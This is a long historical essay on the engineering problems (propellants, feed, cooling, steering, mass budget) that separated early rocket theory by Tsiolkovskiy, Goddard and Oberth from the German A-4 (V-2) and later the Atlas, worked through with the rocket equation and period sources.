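# The engineering problems between rocket theory and working long-range rockets

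## What the theorists had worked out by 1930, and what an army asked for in 1936

The A-4 was the first long-range rocket. The German Army developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, to carry a ton of explosive about 250 kilometres, and it first flew its full course in October 1942. Most people know it as the V-2, short for "Vengeance Weapon 2". Walter Dornberger, who had run the Army's rocket development, recalled in his 1962 lecture *The German V-2* that Hitler gave it this propaganda name in September 1944.

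Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy (1903) had derived the equation that governs the flight of such a machine decades earlier, in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*. Robert Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, and Hermann Oberth (1923), in *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, worked out the same theory independently. By 1930 the three had also described on paper some version of most of the parts that the A-4 would need. Making those parts function took twelve more years of work, much of it expensive. The reasons it took so long matter to historians of engineering and to people who try to forecast a technology from its theory, including those forecasting artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do).

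### From momentum to the rocket equation

A rocket carries everything it pushes against. It burns a fuel with an oxidiser, which supplies the oxygen, and together they are called the propellants. The hot gas leaves through a nozzle and the rocket recoils. The speed of the gas relative to the rocket is the exhaust velocity. Engineers often divide it by standard gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and quote the result in seconds as the specific impulse, so that 2,000 metres per second becomes 204 seconds.

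Take a rocket of mass m moving at speed v in empty space, far from any planet. In a short moment it throws a small mass δ of gas backwards at exhaust velocity c. The gas now moves at v − c, and the rest of the rocket, with mass m − δ, moves slightly faster than before, at v + dv. No outside force acts, so the momentum before and after must be equal:

m v = (m − δ)(v + dv) + δ(v − c)

Multiply this out, drop the product of the two tiny quantities δ and dv, and what remains is m dv = c δ. The rocket's mass has fallen by δ, so the change in mass dm equals −δ, and dv = −c dm/m. Adding up these small gains in speed, from the mass m₀ at launch to the mass m₁ when the engine stops, gives

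v = c ln(m₀/m₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the rocket equation, and the fraction m₀/m₁ is the mass ratio. Tsiolkovskiy got there by the same route. He wrote the ratio as the mass of the explosives over the mass of everything else, which is always one less than the mass ratio, and he pointed out that the final speed does not depend on how quickly or evenly the propellants burn, as long as the exhaust velocity stays the same.

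The table gives the final speed for an exhaust velocity of 2,000 metres per second, a round figure somewhat below the highest Goddard measured with gunpowder.

| Mass ratio | Propellants as a share of launch mass | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 190 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 810 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,390 |
| 3 | 67% | 2,200 |
| 4 | 75% | 2,770 |
| 5 | 80% | 3,220 |
| 10 | 90% | 4,610 |
| 20 | 95% | 5,990 |

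Each doubling of the mass ratio adds 1,390 metres per second. Going from 1 to 2 is easy, since half the launch mass can still be metal and cargo. Going from 10 to 20 means building the whole vehicle, engine and cargo included, out of a twentieth of the launch mass. Final speed, however, rises in direct proportion to exhaust velocity. Goddard pointed out that multiplying the exhaust velocity by five reduces the launch mass needed to send up one pound to its fifth root. A one-pound load that would have required 243 pounds at launch then requires 3.

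Real rockets also lose speed to gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovskiy worked out the gravity loss for a vertical climb. If the engine alone would accelerate the rocket at a constant rate p, and gravity pulls back at g, the rocket reaches only the fraction 1 − g/p of the speed given by the equation. At p = 2g it loses half. At p = g it hovers until the propellants run out and then, as he put it, falls like a stone. A more powerful engine reduces the loss, but he noted that it also requires a stronger and so heavier vehicle. Goddard included gravity, air resistance and the weight of discarded casings in his equation from the start. He found that the most economical climb depended on an unsolved problem in the calculus of variations, so he approximated the answer by dividing the climb into short intervals and treating the forces in each as constant.

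Tsiolkovskiy calculated the exhaust velocity of liquid hydrogen burnt with liquid oxygen from the heat of combustion, 3,825 kilocalories per kilogram of water formed. He assumed that all of this heat turned into motion and got 5,700 metres per second, which he admitted was a little too high. At that exhaust velocity, a rocket with a mass ratio of 4 comes close to the speed at which it would circle the Earth, and one with a mass ratio of 7 nearly reaches escape velocity.

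Goddard did the same calculation in an endnote, but scaled the exhaust speed by the efficiency of nozzles he had fired. For hydrogen and oxygen he got 9,400 to 11,900 feet per second, or about 2,900 to 3,600 metres per second. At those speeds a rocket needs a mass ratio of roughly 9 to 16 to reach orbit, where Tsiolkovskiy's figure had given 4. The physics in the two calculations is the same, but Goddard's measured efficiencies implied a rocket that was much harder to build.

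### What a proposal amounted to

Proposals from before 1930 were developed to one of three levels. Some only named a problem, such as that the tube might melt or the rocket might spin. Others sketched a solution, describing a device and the principle on which it would work. The most developed also gave pressures, temperatures, flow rates and weights from something that had run, so that another engineer could size a part. These levels are easy to confuse in hindsight, because a reader who knows what the finished part looks like can mistake a sketch for a design.

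The theorists were fairly open about what they had left unsolved. Tsiolkovskiy wrote that he had not "attempted to solve the practical problems", and that the solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done. According to the introduction to his posthumous collection *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947), he was still saying in 1926 that he had never claimed a complete solution. Oberth saw no insurmountable difficulty, but he conceded that some questions might need years of experiments, and he deliberately withheld several solutions because no patent protected them. Goddard was the most confident of the three. He wrote that his 1919 paper was "not the description of a working model", but he thought it settled every point that anyone could seriously question, and that only some preliminary experiments remained.

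### Propellants and the nozzle

The theorists had the most data on propellants, since chemists had already measured how much heat each combination releases. Tsiolkovskiy preferred liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and allowed oil or acetylene as a substitute for the hydrogen. He thought that liquefying hydrogen presented no special difficulty, which was optimistic for 1903, and he became less enthusiastic about hydrogen in later years. Oberth chose a mixture of alcohol and water, burnt with liquid oxygen, for the lower part of his rocket, and hydrogen with oxygen for the upper part. He did so partly because hydrogen's low density requires large, heavy tanks, and their extra width increases drag in the thick air at the start of the flight.

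Goddard used smokeless powder in 1919 and mentioned hydrogen and oxygen only in an endnote, where he granted them several advantages "except for difficulties of application". One of his two 1914 patents covered a liquid-fuel gun rocket, according to History of Information's *Robert Goddard Publishes the Earliest Practical Treatise on the Development of Rocketry*. He began serious work on liquids in 1921 and soon settled on petrol with liquid oxygen.

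The German Army's engineers burnt alcohol and liquid oxygen, Oberth's pair for the lower stage, in their first engine test in 1932, and the A-4 burnt the same pair ten years later. The choice of propellants was therefore sound and early, but engineers could not work out from the heat of combustion how to mix two liquids, one of them at about −183 °C, quickly enough for them to burn inside a small chamber. The injector does this by spraying fuel and oxidiser into the combustion chamber. In 1903 Tsiolkovskiy had written only that the liquids should enter the narrow end of a tube in a fixed ratio and combine there progressively.

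Of the three, Goddard went furthest on the nozzle. He found that ordinary rockets of the time turned about 2 per cent of the heat of their powder into motion of the gas, which left at some 1,000 feet per second. He fired small charges in strong steel chambers with smooth tapered nozzles, on the principle De Laval had used in his steam turbine, and computed the gas speed from the recoil. In the best shots, the efficiency was over 64 per cent and the gas left at nearly 8,000 feet (about 2,400 metres) per second. He repeated the firings in a vacuum to show that a rocket does not need air to push against, and the gas came out at about the same speed or slightly faster.

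These published results were solid and backed by usable engineering data. Oberth's *The Rocket Pioneers* (2025), a reprint of the addendum he wrote in May 1923 after reading Goddard, praises them for this. Oberth wrote that Goddard had been able to experiment with considerable resources, while he himself had mostly had to treat the problem theoretically.

These results also came from single shots in heavy steel chambers. In the original tests, the chamber and its fittings weighed 120 times as much as the charge, though Goddard later reduced the ratio to 22 for one design. A short firing in such a heavy chamber does not show whether a thin-walled one can survive a minute of continuous burning.

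### Feeding and cooling the engine

Propellants have to enter the chamber against the pressure of the gas burning in it. A designer can pressurize the tanks enough to force the propellants in, a method called pressure feed, but this makes the tanks heavy. Alternatively, he can keep the tanks thin and use pumps. A turbopump is a set of propellant pumps driven by a turbine.

Tsiolkovskiy assumed pumps in 1903 but gave no details. His 1926 work has a section on an engine for the fuel pump, and his 1927 work has one on the dimensions of the pumps and the nozzle, next to a list of proposed experiments. Oberth gave numbers for his Model B, a small research rocket for the upper atmosphere. A pump would raise the hydrogen to 5 atmospheres. The pump, oxygen tank and reinforcements together would weigh half a kilogram, and the hydrogen tank, with walls 0.0144 millimetres thick, would weigh 33 grams.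 These figures were not based on any workshop work, and they would have been very hard to meet even half a century later.

In 1919 Goddard proposed to avoid pumping altogether. A chamber strong enough for high pressure is heavy, so he planned to make it small and load it with one powder cartridge after another, as a machine gun does. Most of the rocket could then be propellant. He combined this with what engineers now call staging, in which a large rocket carries a small one and releases it at the top of its climb. He held patents on both ideas and considered them "self-evidently operative", so he thought it unnecessary to test them before publishing. He then spent about four years on the reloading mechanism, with many failures, before he gave it up and switched to continuous burning.

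Cooling worried Tsiolkovskiy from the outset. To keep the wall of the tube strong, he designed a jacket around it in which circulating liquid metal would carry heat from the burning end to the flared end, where the expanding gas is cool. Since part of the wall might melt anyway, he suggested lining it with carbon or tungsten. He added that the cold liquid propellants might flow around the jacket, or around the tube itself, and that experience would show which was better.

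This last remark comes close to what engineers later called regenerative cooling, in which one of the propellants flows between the double walls of the chamber before it is burnt. Tsiolkovskiy did not calculate how much heat the wall would absorb, or how fast the liquid would have to flow to carry it away. He relied on a reported measurement that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air, but warned that he could not vouch for it. Years later, after a German critic had shown it to be wrong, he withdrew it.

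The other two, Oberth and Goddard, approached the heat differently. Oberth at one point chose a mixture for his upper stage with far more hydrogen than the oxygen could burn, because a richer mixture burns cooler. It had 1 part hydrogen to 1.43 parts oxygen by weight, while complete burning needs 1 to 8. In the 1923 addendum he also expected a thin layer of ice to form on the nozzle wall of his hydrogen rocket, and counted it as a source of friction. Goddard's later patents included film cooling, which protects the inner wall with a thin layer of fuel that enters through small holes. The A-4 used both film cooling and regenerative cooling. Before 1930 neither method had data that an outsider could have used.

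### Steering

People often confuse attitude control, which keeps the rocket pointed in the commanded direction, with guidance, which brings it to the speed, position and direction of travel from which it will fall on its target.

On attitude control, Tsiolkovskiy's paper of 1903 is remarkable. A rocket turns if the line of thrust misses its centre of mass, and the line always will miss slightly, he argued, because the centre shifts as the propellants drain. He then went through ways of correcting the error:

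- shifting a small weight inside the rocket;
- rudders mounted on the outside, close to the mouth of the nozzle;
- turning the mouth of the nozzle itself;
- a plate in the exhaust, to stop the rocket from rolling about its long axis.

The plate is an early form of the jet vane, a small rudder in the exhaust that works even when the rocket is moving too slowly for its fins to be effective. All four ideas are ways to move the rocket, but none includes a way to detect that it has turned.

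He ruled out using a weight on a string to sense the rocket's orientation. Inside an accelerating rocket, the string lines up with the thrust whichever way the rocket points, because gravity pulls the rocket and the weight alike. He proposed instead to focus the Sun's image onto a sensitive spot, to use a magnetic needle, or to mount two discs spinning rapidly in different planes inside a freely hung chamber. This last device was, in modern terms, a gyroscope driving an automatic pilot. The chamber would keep its direction relative to the stars while the rocket turned around it, and fine springs would register the difference and switch on an electric current to make the correction.

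He only sketched these ideas. He gave no speed for the discs, no figure for how far friction would make them drift in a minute, and no estimate of how quickly errors must be corrected to keep the rocket from swinging more and more widely. The plate in the exhaust would be exposed to the same gas that threatened to melt the nozzle. Goddard's 1919 paper proposed gyroscopes for a different purpose, to hold instruments in a fixed direction while they measured radiation from the Sun. His patents on jet rudders and stabilisation came later.

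Nobody had worked on guidance to a target, unsurprisingly, since the three men wanted to explore the upper air and the planets. Tsiolkovskiy wrote that automatic instruments should control the rocket's motion and the force of the explosion on a fixed schedule, and that everything depended on a reliable regulator. The crucial step for a weapon is the cut-off, shutting down the engine at the speed that gives the desired range, but no publication offered an instrument that could measure a rocket's speed from inside it.

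### The requirement of March 1936

In the autumn of 1929 the research department of the German Army's Board of Ordnance, under Karl Becker, began to investigate rockets as a way to carry explosives. Its officers read everything they could find, which Dornberger recalled as a few books, some articles in trade papers, and much wishful thinking. They lacked technical data. Dornberger added that the Germans never saw almost nine-tenths of Goddard's patents, especially those on jet rudders, film cooling, stabilisation and control.

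Dornberger had a stake in his team's being seen as original, and he was speaking more than thirty years after the search began. Four of Goddard's patents were also easy to trace, since he had printed their numbers in 1919. But those four covered the ideas behind his powder rocket, and the theorists' own books support the general complaint. Anyone who read Tsiolkovskiy or Oberth in 1930 would have learnt that cooling and steering were solvable, but would still have had to work out how. Tsiolkovskiy's work was also little known outside Russia.

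Theory had settled little inside the Army by 1931. That year the ballistics branch had an experimental chamber that produced 60 pounds of thrust but weighed 400 pounds with its tanks. A branch chief concluded in a written report that a liquid-fuel rocket could never lift itself off the ground, and by Dornberger's account the report almost ended the work. Nobody could refute him with the rocket equation, because it gives the speed of a rocket with a working engine and a known mass ratio, and there was not yet a credible mass figure for such an engine.

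By the beginning of 1936 Dornberger's group had a working engine and had flown one small rocket, the A-2, to a height of a mile and a half, but the group had no weapon in mind. Dornberger said that no superior gave it a written requirement for one between 1932 and 1945. In January 1936 Becker told him he would have to prove the rocket's military value if he wanted more money. So Dornberger himself set the requirement that determined the size of the A-4, and he framed it to win over the people who funded the project.

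One day in March 1936, in a small office on the proving ground near Berlin, Wernher von Braun, the group's young chief engineer, and the designer Walter Riedel spent an hour debating how large the test stands at Peenemünde should be. Dornberger then put his fist on the table and told them what he wanted.

He was an artilleryman, and his benchmark was the Paris Gun, the most famous long-range gun of the First World War, which threw 22 pounds of explosive 78 miles. The rocket was to carry a hundred times as much explosive (2,200 pounds, or one metric ton) twice as far (156 miles, or 251 kilometres). It was to miss by no more than 0.3 per cent of the range, where conventional guns missed by 4 to 5 per cent. It also had to travel in one piece, by road through small villages and by rail through any European tunnel, which limited it to 42 feet in length and 9 feet across the fins. A designer whose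 rocket comes out too heavy can normally add propellant, but these dimensions limited how much he could add.

From the range, the group calculated that the rocket had to be travelling at 3,600 miles per hour, or about 1,600 metres per second, when its engine shut off. A rough check supports this figure. Without air resistance, a body launched at 45 degrees has a range of its speed squared divided by g, which here is 264 kilometres. At an exhaust velocity of 2,000 metres per second, a mass ratio of about 3 would be enough to reach this speed, with some margin for losses to gravity and air resistance.

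The same formula shows how precisely the rocket's speed had to be controlled. The allowed error, three-tenths of a per cent of the range, was about 750 metres. Because the range grows with the square of the speed, an error of one part in a thousand in the speed moves the point of impact by two parts in a thousand, which is two-thirds of the allowance. Dornberger's group set one part in a thousand as the precision for the cut-off. He recalled that at the time they did not know what an accelerometer looked like, let alone the kind that adds up acceleration to give speed. Experts also considered it proven that a body with fins could not fly stably faster than sound, and the new rocket would reach four and a half times that speed.

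According to the calculations, the engine had to produce 55,000 pounds of thrust for 65 seconds, but the group's largest combustion chamber produced 3,300 pounds. Thrust is the mass of gas that leaves each second multiplied by the exhaust velocity. At 2,000 metres per second, the existing chamber burnt about 7 kilograms of propellants a second, and the new one would have to burn more than 120.

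## How light the rocket had to be

The branch chief who wrote off the liquid-fuel rocket in 1931 based his judgment on one measurement. The Army's test engine produced 60 pounds of thrust, but the engine and its tanks weighed 400 pounds, so it could hold up only 15 per cent of its own weight. He described that engine correctly but wrongly assumed that liquid-fuel engines in general had the same ratio of thrust to weight. This one was very small and sat on a test stand, where nobody had to save weight. By 1942 the A-4's engine produced about 940 times as much thrust, while the engine and its tanks together weighed only about six times as much as those of 1931.

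### Why size helps

Part of this improvement comes from size alone. Valves, pipe joints and instruments do not shrink in proportion to the rocket, and a workshop cannot weld sheet metal below a certain thickness. A tank with every dimension doubled but the same wall thickness holds eight times as much and uses only four times the metal.

Making a tank larger stops reducing its weight per unit of volume once the pressure inside sets the thickness of the wall. A round tank of radius r under pressure p needs a wall about pr/σ thick, where σ is the stress the metal can bear. The area of the wall grows as r², so its weight grows as pr³/σ, in proportion to the volume. From then on, only a lower pressure or a stronger metal makes the tank lighter for what it holds.

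Schulze (1965), in *Technical Data on the Development of the A4 V-2*, compiled the weights of the German rockets for NASA from Peenemünde documents. Thrust in the table is the weight, in kilograms, that the engine could just hold up. The last column is an estimate of the propellant burnt, calculated from thrust and burning time with an assumed exhaust velocity of 2,000 metres per second. The smaller engines had slower exhausts, so they probably burnt somewhat more than the estimate.

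| Rocket | Launch weight (kg) | Thrust (kg) | Burning time (s) | Propellants burnt, share of launch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 (1932–33) | 150 | 300 | 16 | 16% |
| A-3 (1936–37) | 750 | 1,500 | 45 | 44% |
| A-4 (1942) | 12,520 | 25,000 | 65 | 64% |

Each of the three engines produced thrust equal to twice its rocket's launch weight, so liftoff was no longer the difficulty after the A-1. Later engines could burn for longer, and burn time depended on how much of the rocket was propellant. The A-1 never flew, but the A-2, which had the same weight and thrust, flew in December 1934 and refuted the 1931 argument.

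The effect of size is clearest in the control equipment. The A-1's gyroscope assembly weighed 90 pounds (41 kilograms), more than a quarter of the rocket's total weight. In the much larger A-4, the whole control compartment made up less than 4 per cent.

### Where the A-4's weight went

A translated German manual, reproduced in *German Explosive Ordnance* (2019), lists the A-4's weight part by part. The table groups its entries.

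| Part | Mass (kg) | Share of launch mass |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead: 750 kg of explosive in a 250 kg nose | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| Control compartment | 480 | 3.7% |
| Shell of the middle section, with frames and cables | 545 | 4.2% |
| Oxygen tank and alcohol tank | 197 | 1.5% |
| Engine, with pumps and the steam plant that drives them | 931 | 7.2% |
| Tail and fins, with the motors for the rudders | 750 | 5.8% |
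| Small parts | 105 | 0.8% |
| Liquid oxygen | 4,900 | 38.0% |
| Alcohol, diluted with water | 3,800 | 29.5% |
| Chemicals for the steam plant | 188 | 1.5% |
| Total | about 12,900 | 100% |

The White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) gives 28,413 pounds as the launch weight of the captured A-4s that Americans fired in New Mexico after the war. This is probably not an independent check on the manual's figures, because it converts to 12,888 kilograms, exactly the sum of the manual's figures for the empty rocket (rounded to 4,000 kilograms) and its four filled tanks.

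Perring (1945), a deputy director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, gave a better comparison in a talk to British engineers, *The Mechanism of the German Rocket Bomb (“V2”)*. He put the rocket's weight at 13 per cent structure, 8 per cent power plant, 69 per cent propellants, 2 per cent equipment and 8 per cent warhead, much the same as the manual's figures. He compared this with a fast bomber, which was 29 per cent structure and 19 per cent fuel. A bomber takes its oxygen from the air, but a rocket must carry oxidiser as well as fuel. If the two together made up only 19 per cent of its weight, a rocket with an exhaust velocity of 2,000 metres per second would reach only about 420 metres per second, before any losses.

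The lightest part for its job was the pair of tanks, which weighed 197 kilograms and held 8,700 kilograms of propellant. They could be made of thin light alloy for two reasons. Pumps supplied the pressure the engine needed, so the tanks held only about one and a half atmospheres, and a separate steel body around them carried the loads of flight. That body had a skin about 0.6 millimetres thick over lengthwise ribs and ring-shaped frames.

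The oxygen tank was at about −185 °C, and by German and British estimates the skin around it reached 600 °C or a little more in flight. A tank fixed rigidly to that skin would have torn as the tank shrank and the skin expanded, so the designers let the oxygen tank slide in guides. But this meant that the rocket carried two shells, an inner one to hold the liquids and an outer one to bear the loads, and the outer shell weighed more than twice as much as the tanks.

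Saving weight also meant a smaller warhead. Dornberger had wanted a ton of explosive, but the finished nose weighed a ton in total, and a quarter of that was casing.

### From weight to speed

If the A-4 had used up all its liquids, its mass would have fallen from 12,900 kilograms to about 4,000, a mass ratio of 3.22. In practice, some of the liquid was left over. The manual gives a flow of 130 kilograms a second for 60 to 63 seconds, which uses at most 8,190 of the 8,700 kilograms on board and lowers the mass ratio to 2.83.

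The exhaust velocity was not constant either. The manual's figures for thrust and flow give 1,940 metres per second on the ground. Perring reported that the thrust rose from 60,000 pounds to almost 70,000 as the outside air thinned. With an unchanged flow, that means an exhaust velocity of about 2,260 at the end. The midpoint, 2,100, is a fair average for the climb. The rocket equation then gives:

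- 2,100 × ln 3.22 ≈ 2,450 metres per second, if nothing was left over;
- 2,100 × ln 2.83 ≈ 2,180 metres per second, at the manual's flow and longest burning time.

Gravity caused the largest loss of speed. A rocket climbing vertically for 63 seconds would lose 9.81 × 63, or about 620 metres per second. The A-4 lost closer to 550, because it tilted gradually to 47 degrees from the vertical at cut-off, and only the part of gravity that acts along the path slows a rocket.

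Drag is harder to estimate because it depends on speed and air density at every moment. *Thrust and the rocket equation*, an online teaching example, calculates its effect numerically for an A-4 fired straight up with a somewhat better engine. The rocket reaches 1,956 metres per second, compared with about 2,780 from the rocket equation alone for the same inputs. Gravity accounts for about 590 of the 820 difference, and drag for the remaining 230 or so.

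Subtracting both losses leaves a speed of between 1,400 and 1,670 metres per second. Dornberger's group calculated in 1936 that they needed 3,600 miles per hour, or about 1,600 metres per second. The manual gives 1,500 for the finished rocket, and Schulze lists the same speed at cut-off on the first full flight, on 3 October 1942.

The slightly lower speed was still enough to reach the 251 kilometres that Dornberger wanted. When the engine stopped, the A-4 was already 28 kilometres up and 25 kilometres downrange. Without air resistance, a rocket travelling at 1,500 metres per second from that point would land about 255 kilometres further on, for a total range of 280 kilometres.

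The rocket could carry little extra metal, however. Each additional 100 kilograms of empty weight would have lowered the final speed by about 36 metres per second and shortened the range by about 13 kilometres. Doubling the tanks' weight would have shortened the range by about 25 kilometres, most of the margin.

The A-3 had been much further from these proportions, though its published figures conflict. Zak's *A3* gives a launch mass of 740 to 750 kilograms, including 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) of propellants. The resulting mass ratio of about 2.5 is hard to believe, because such a rocket should have passed the speed of sound comfortably, yet Zak also reports that a growing load of instruments had put that speed out of reach. Schulze lists the A-5, which kept the same engine in a slightly heavier body, at 1,200 pounds empty and 1,800 at launch, a ratio of only 1.5. The A-3's thrust and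 burning time imply a ratio of about 1.8.

Even by the lowest estimate, empty weight made up 40 per cent of the A-3, although it carried no warhead. On the A-4 the share was 31 per cent, including the warhead. Much of the difference came from the feed system. The A-3 had no pumps, so its tanks had to withstand 294 pounds per square inch, about 20 atmospheres.

### Why a bigger A-4 would not have crossed an ocean

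Building a larger A-4 would not have solved the problem of range, because the rocket's proportions limited its speed. Without its warhead, the A-4 was one quarter empty rocket and three quarters liquids by mass. A larger copy with the same proportions could not exceed a mass ratio of 4, however large it was and however small its warhead, so its final speed could not exceed about 2,900 metres per second before losses.

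To coast to a target 5,500 kilometres away, a warhead needs a speed of about 6,100 metres per second. Overcoming gravity and air resistance takes about 800 more, so a rocket with an exhaust velocity of 2,100 metres per second needs a mass ratio of about 27. Its engine, tanks, controls and warhead together would have to weigh less than 4 per cent of the launch weight, roughly the share taken up by the A-4's control compartment alone.

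Peenemünde's own answer was the A-9/A-10, a winged rocket the size of the A-4 on top of a booster, the A-10. Schulze gives the booster a weight of 101,580 kilograms, 200 tonnes of thrust for 50 seconds and a planned range of 5,500 kilometres. By the rocket equation, such a booster would add only 1,100 to 1,300 metres per second to the speed the upper rocket could reach alone. The pair would have reached perhaps 3,000 metres per second after losses, enough for about 1,000 kilometres of free fall. The winged rocket would have had to glide the rest of the way, which looks far too optimistic. Neither rocket got past the design stage, and Dornberger stopped such planning in the autumn of 1943 because the A-4 still had too many faults. One winged A-4, meant to glide about 450 kilometres, launched successfully in January 1945, but a wing failed.

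Stacking works if there are enough stages, but the rocket becomes very heavy. Perring suggested replacing the warhead of a very big rocket with a smaller rocket, and the warhead of that one with an A-4, and thought that the top stage could escape the Earth. Three stages with the A-4's proportions would reach about 7,400 metres per second before losses, well short of escape speed but enough for the 5,500-kilometre flight. Each stage, including its load, has to weigh about 12.9 times as much as the load alone, so delivering a one-tonne warhead would take a rocket of some 2,100 tonnes. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, weighed about 118 tonnes when fuelled. It burnt a better fuel, but much of the difference came from how its builders saved metal.

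### What changed after 1945

**The tanks were also the body.** In 1946 the American aircraft company Convair began studying missiles with a range of 1,500 to 5,000 miles, under the project name MX-774. Its chief designer, Karel Bossart, described the rocket as "of the V-2 type" in *Characteristics of MX-774 Test Vehicle* (1947), but he had removed the V-2's second shell. According to Convair's *MX-774 Ground to Ground Missile Activity* (1947), the welded aluminium tanks themselves formed the middle of the fuselage, and compressed gas kept them under constant pressure.

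Pressure inside a rocket's tanks helps them carry the loads of flight by stretching their walls. A thin wall in tension does not buckle until those loads have cancelled the tension. If the A-4's tanks could have done the job of its 418-kilogram outer shell without getting heavier, removing the shell would have added around 160 metres per second to the rocket's speed, or some 60 kilometres to its range.

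By December 1947 the project had shrunk to a few test vehicles. Three flew in July, September and December 1948, and the last reached 30 miles, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum's *The V-2 and Project MX-774*. Bossart then took the idea to its limit in the Atlas, whose stainless steel tanks were 0.020 inches (half a millimetre) thick, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Atlas Launch System*. The A-4's skin had been almost as thin, but it needed ribs, frames and separate tanks beneath it, while the Atlas had very little besides the skin. The Atlas's empty airframe weighed less than 2 per cent as much as its propellants, compared with 17 per cent for the A-4's middle section and tail.

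Oberth had come close to this in 1923. The foil-thin hydrogen tank of his Model B would have needed internal gas pressure to keep its shape.

The A-4 came down in one piece, so its whole body had to survive reentry as well as the climb, and many broke up on the way down. If the warhead separates after the engine stops, only the warhead needs protection, and the tanks need only be strong enough for the climb. Convair's 1947 test vehicle used an explosive cord to cut off its nose cone in flight, but this was to release a parachute that would save the instruments. The Atlas B, which first flew on 19 July 1958, had a detachable nose cone, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. Goddard's staged rockets also had to separate in flight, but their purpose in doing so was to shed dead weight. None of the three theorists was designing a weapon,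 so none had a reason to ask how the load should come down without its rocket.

Goddard and Oberth had fully foreseen staging by 1923, but engineers were not confident that a second engine would light high above the ground. The Atlas avoided this risk by starting all its engines on the launch stand, so that the crew could abort if one failed. It later dropped its two large boosters, along with their pumps and fairing, but kept its tanks. A rocket needs its greatest thrust at the start, when it is full, and by the end most of the engine is dead weight. On the A-4, the engine made up nearly a quarter of the weight left after the propellants were gone.

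When a rocket re-enters the atmosphere, each kilogram of air that its nose brings to rest gains energy equal to half the square of the rocket's speed. For the A-4, Perring estimated that this air reached about 1,400 K. The skin stayed cooler because it radiated and conducted heat away, and Perring found no sign that it had passed 650 °C, which plain steel could withstand. A warhead arriving at 7,000 metres per second gives each kilogram of air about twenty times as much energy as the A-4 did.

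Convair's engineers were already studying the heating problem in 1947. They calculated how air molecules would split apart in the hot layer next to the surface, a process that absorbs some of the heat. In the early 1950s H. Julian Allen, an aerodynamicist at the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, found that the nose should be blunt. A sharp nose like the A-4's keeps the shock wave close to the surface, and much of the heat goes into the metal. A blunt nose pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it and leaves most of the heat in the air that streams past. The first Atlas nose cones were blunt.

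In 1920 Goddard suggested protecting a returning vehicle with layers of a hard substance that resists melting, separated by a poor conductor of heat. He reasoned that meteors reach the ground with cold interiors. He did not propose a blunt nose, and designers of fast projectiles had good reason to prefer a sharp one, because it has less drag.

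## Burning the propellants without melting the chamber

The gas inside the A-4's engine reached about 2,660 °C, according to the Deutsches Museum, while the air at the rocket's nose reached about 1,100 °C at top speed. The engine ran for about 65 seconds, and its chamber was made of mild steel, which melts at about 1,500 °C.

A rocket engine needs hot gas because exhaust velocity rises with the square root of gas temperature. If the propellants mix badly, some leave the nozzle unburnt, and the gas is cooler and slower than it could be. Better mixing makes the gas hotter, but it also heats the wall more. If it raises the gas temperature by 10 per cent, the exhaust velocity rises by about 5 per cent and the heat entering a wall at 600 °C rises by about 14 per cent. An improved injector could therefore burn through a chamber that had survived the old one. Better mixing was still worth pursuing,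 because each extra 1 per cent of exhaust velocity gave the A-4 about 22 metres per second more speed and some 8 kilometres more range.

Sokolsky (1971), a Soviet historian of rocketry, found that early theorists designing spacecraft looked first for the propellants with the most energy per kilogram. The German engineers had to keep a steel chamber wall intact, so they added water to their fuel.

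### How much heat the alcohol could carry away

The A-4 relied mainly on regenerative cooling. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society, alcohol entered the double wall through six pipes near the mouth of the nozzle and flowed up to the injectors at the top of the chamber.

By a rough calculation, this stream could absorb only about 3 per cent of the flame's heat. The Deutsches Museum lists a flow of 58 kilograms of diluted alcohol and 72 kilograms of oxygen a second. It takes about 3 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of the alcohol mixture by one degree, and at the pressure in the jacket the mixture boils at around 180 °C. If it starts at 15 °C, it can absorb about 29 megawatts (58 × 3 × 165 kilojoules a second) before it boils. Burning releases about 13 megajoules for each kilogram of oxygen used, so the flame produced about 940 megawatts.

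For the engine as a whole, 3 per cent was enough, because most of the gas leaves without touching the wall. In a fast, turbulent flow, each square metre of wall receives about as much heat as one six-hundredth of the gas crossing a square metre of the stream would give up in cooling to the wall's temperature. The heating therefore depends mostly on how tightly the gas is squeezed. The table applies this rule to the diameters Perring gave for captured engines, assuming that the gas is 2,000 degrees hotter than the wall and gives up 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it cools.

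| Place | Diameter (m) | Gas flow (kg per second per m²) | Heat into the wall (MW per m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest part of the chamber | 0.95 | 180 | 1.5 |
| Throat, the narrowest part of the nozzle | 0.40 | 1,020 | 8 |
| Mouth of the nozzle | 0.73 | 310 | 2.5 |

Over the whole inner surface, this adds up to roughly 10 megawatts, a third of what the alcohol could absorb. It would have warmed the alcohol by only about 60 degrees.

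The throat was the weak point. It took in eight megawatts of heat per square metre, some fifty times what passes through the base of an electric kettle. Without cooling, a steel wall 3 millimetres thick would melt there in about three seconds. With cooling, the inner face would still have to be about 600 degrees hotter than the outer face to drive that much heat through the steel. The outer face would in turn have to be about 500 degrees hotter than the alcohol cooling it, even if the alcohol flowed past at 10 metres per second. The inner face would therefore reach around 1,150 °C, where mild steel has almost no strength.

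The alcohol next to metal that hot would also boil, even though the rest of the stream stayed cool. A few bubbles help by stirring the liquid, but if they merge into a continuous layer of vapour, the layer insulates the wall from the liquid and the wall burns through within seconds. Tsiolkovskiy's proposed jacket of circulating liquid metal would have reduced the boiling, but heat would have passed through the steel no more easily. A designer could make the wall thinner, speed up the coolant, cool the flame, or keep the flame away from the wall. The Germans eventually did the last two.

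### From the first explosion to the A-3

At first, the Army's engineers had trouble lighting an engine. In the autumn of 1932 they built a test stand at Kummersdorf, the proving ground near Berlin, for engines of up to 3,000 pounds of thrust. Just before Christmas they tested a chamber designed for 600 pounds. Dornberger recalled that alcohol and oxygen were already pouring out of the nozzle when someone held a torch on a long stick to its mouth. The fuel ignited and exploded, wrecking the stand, which took three months to repair.

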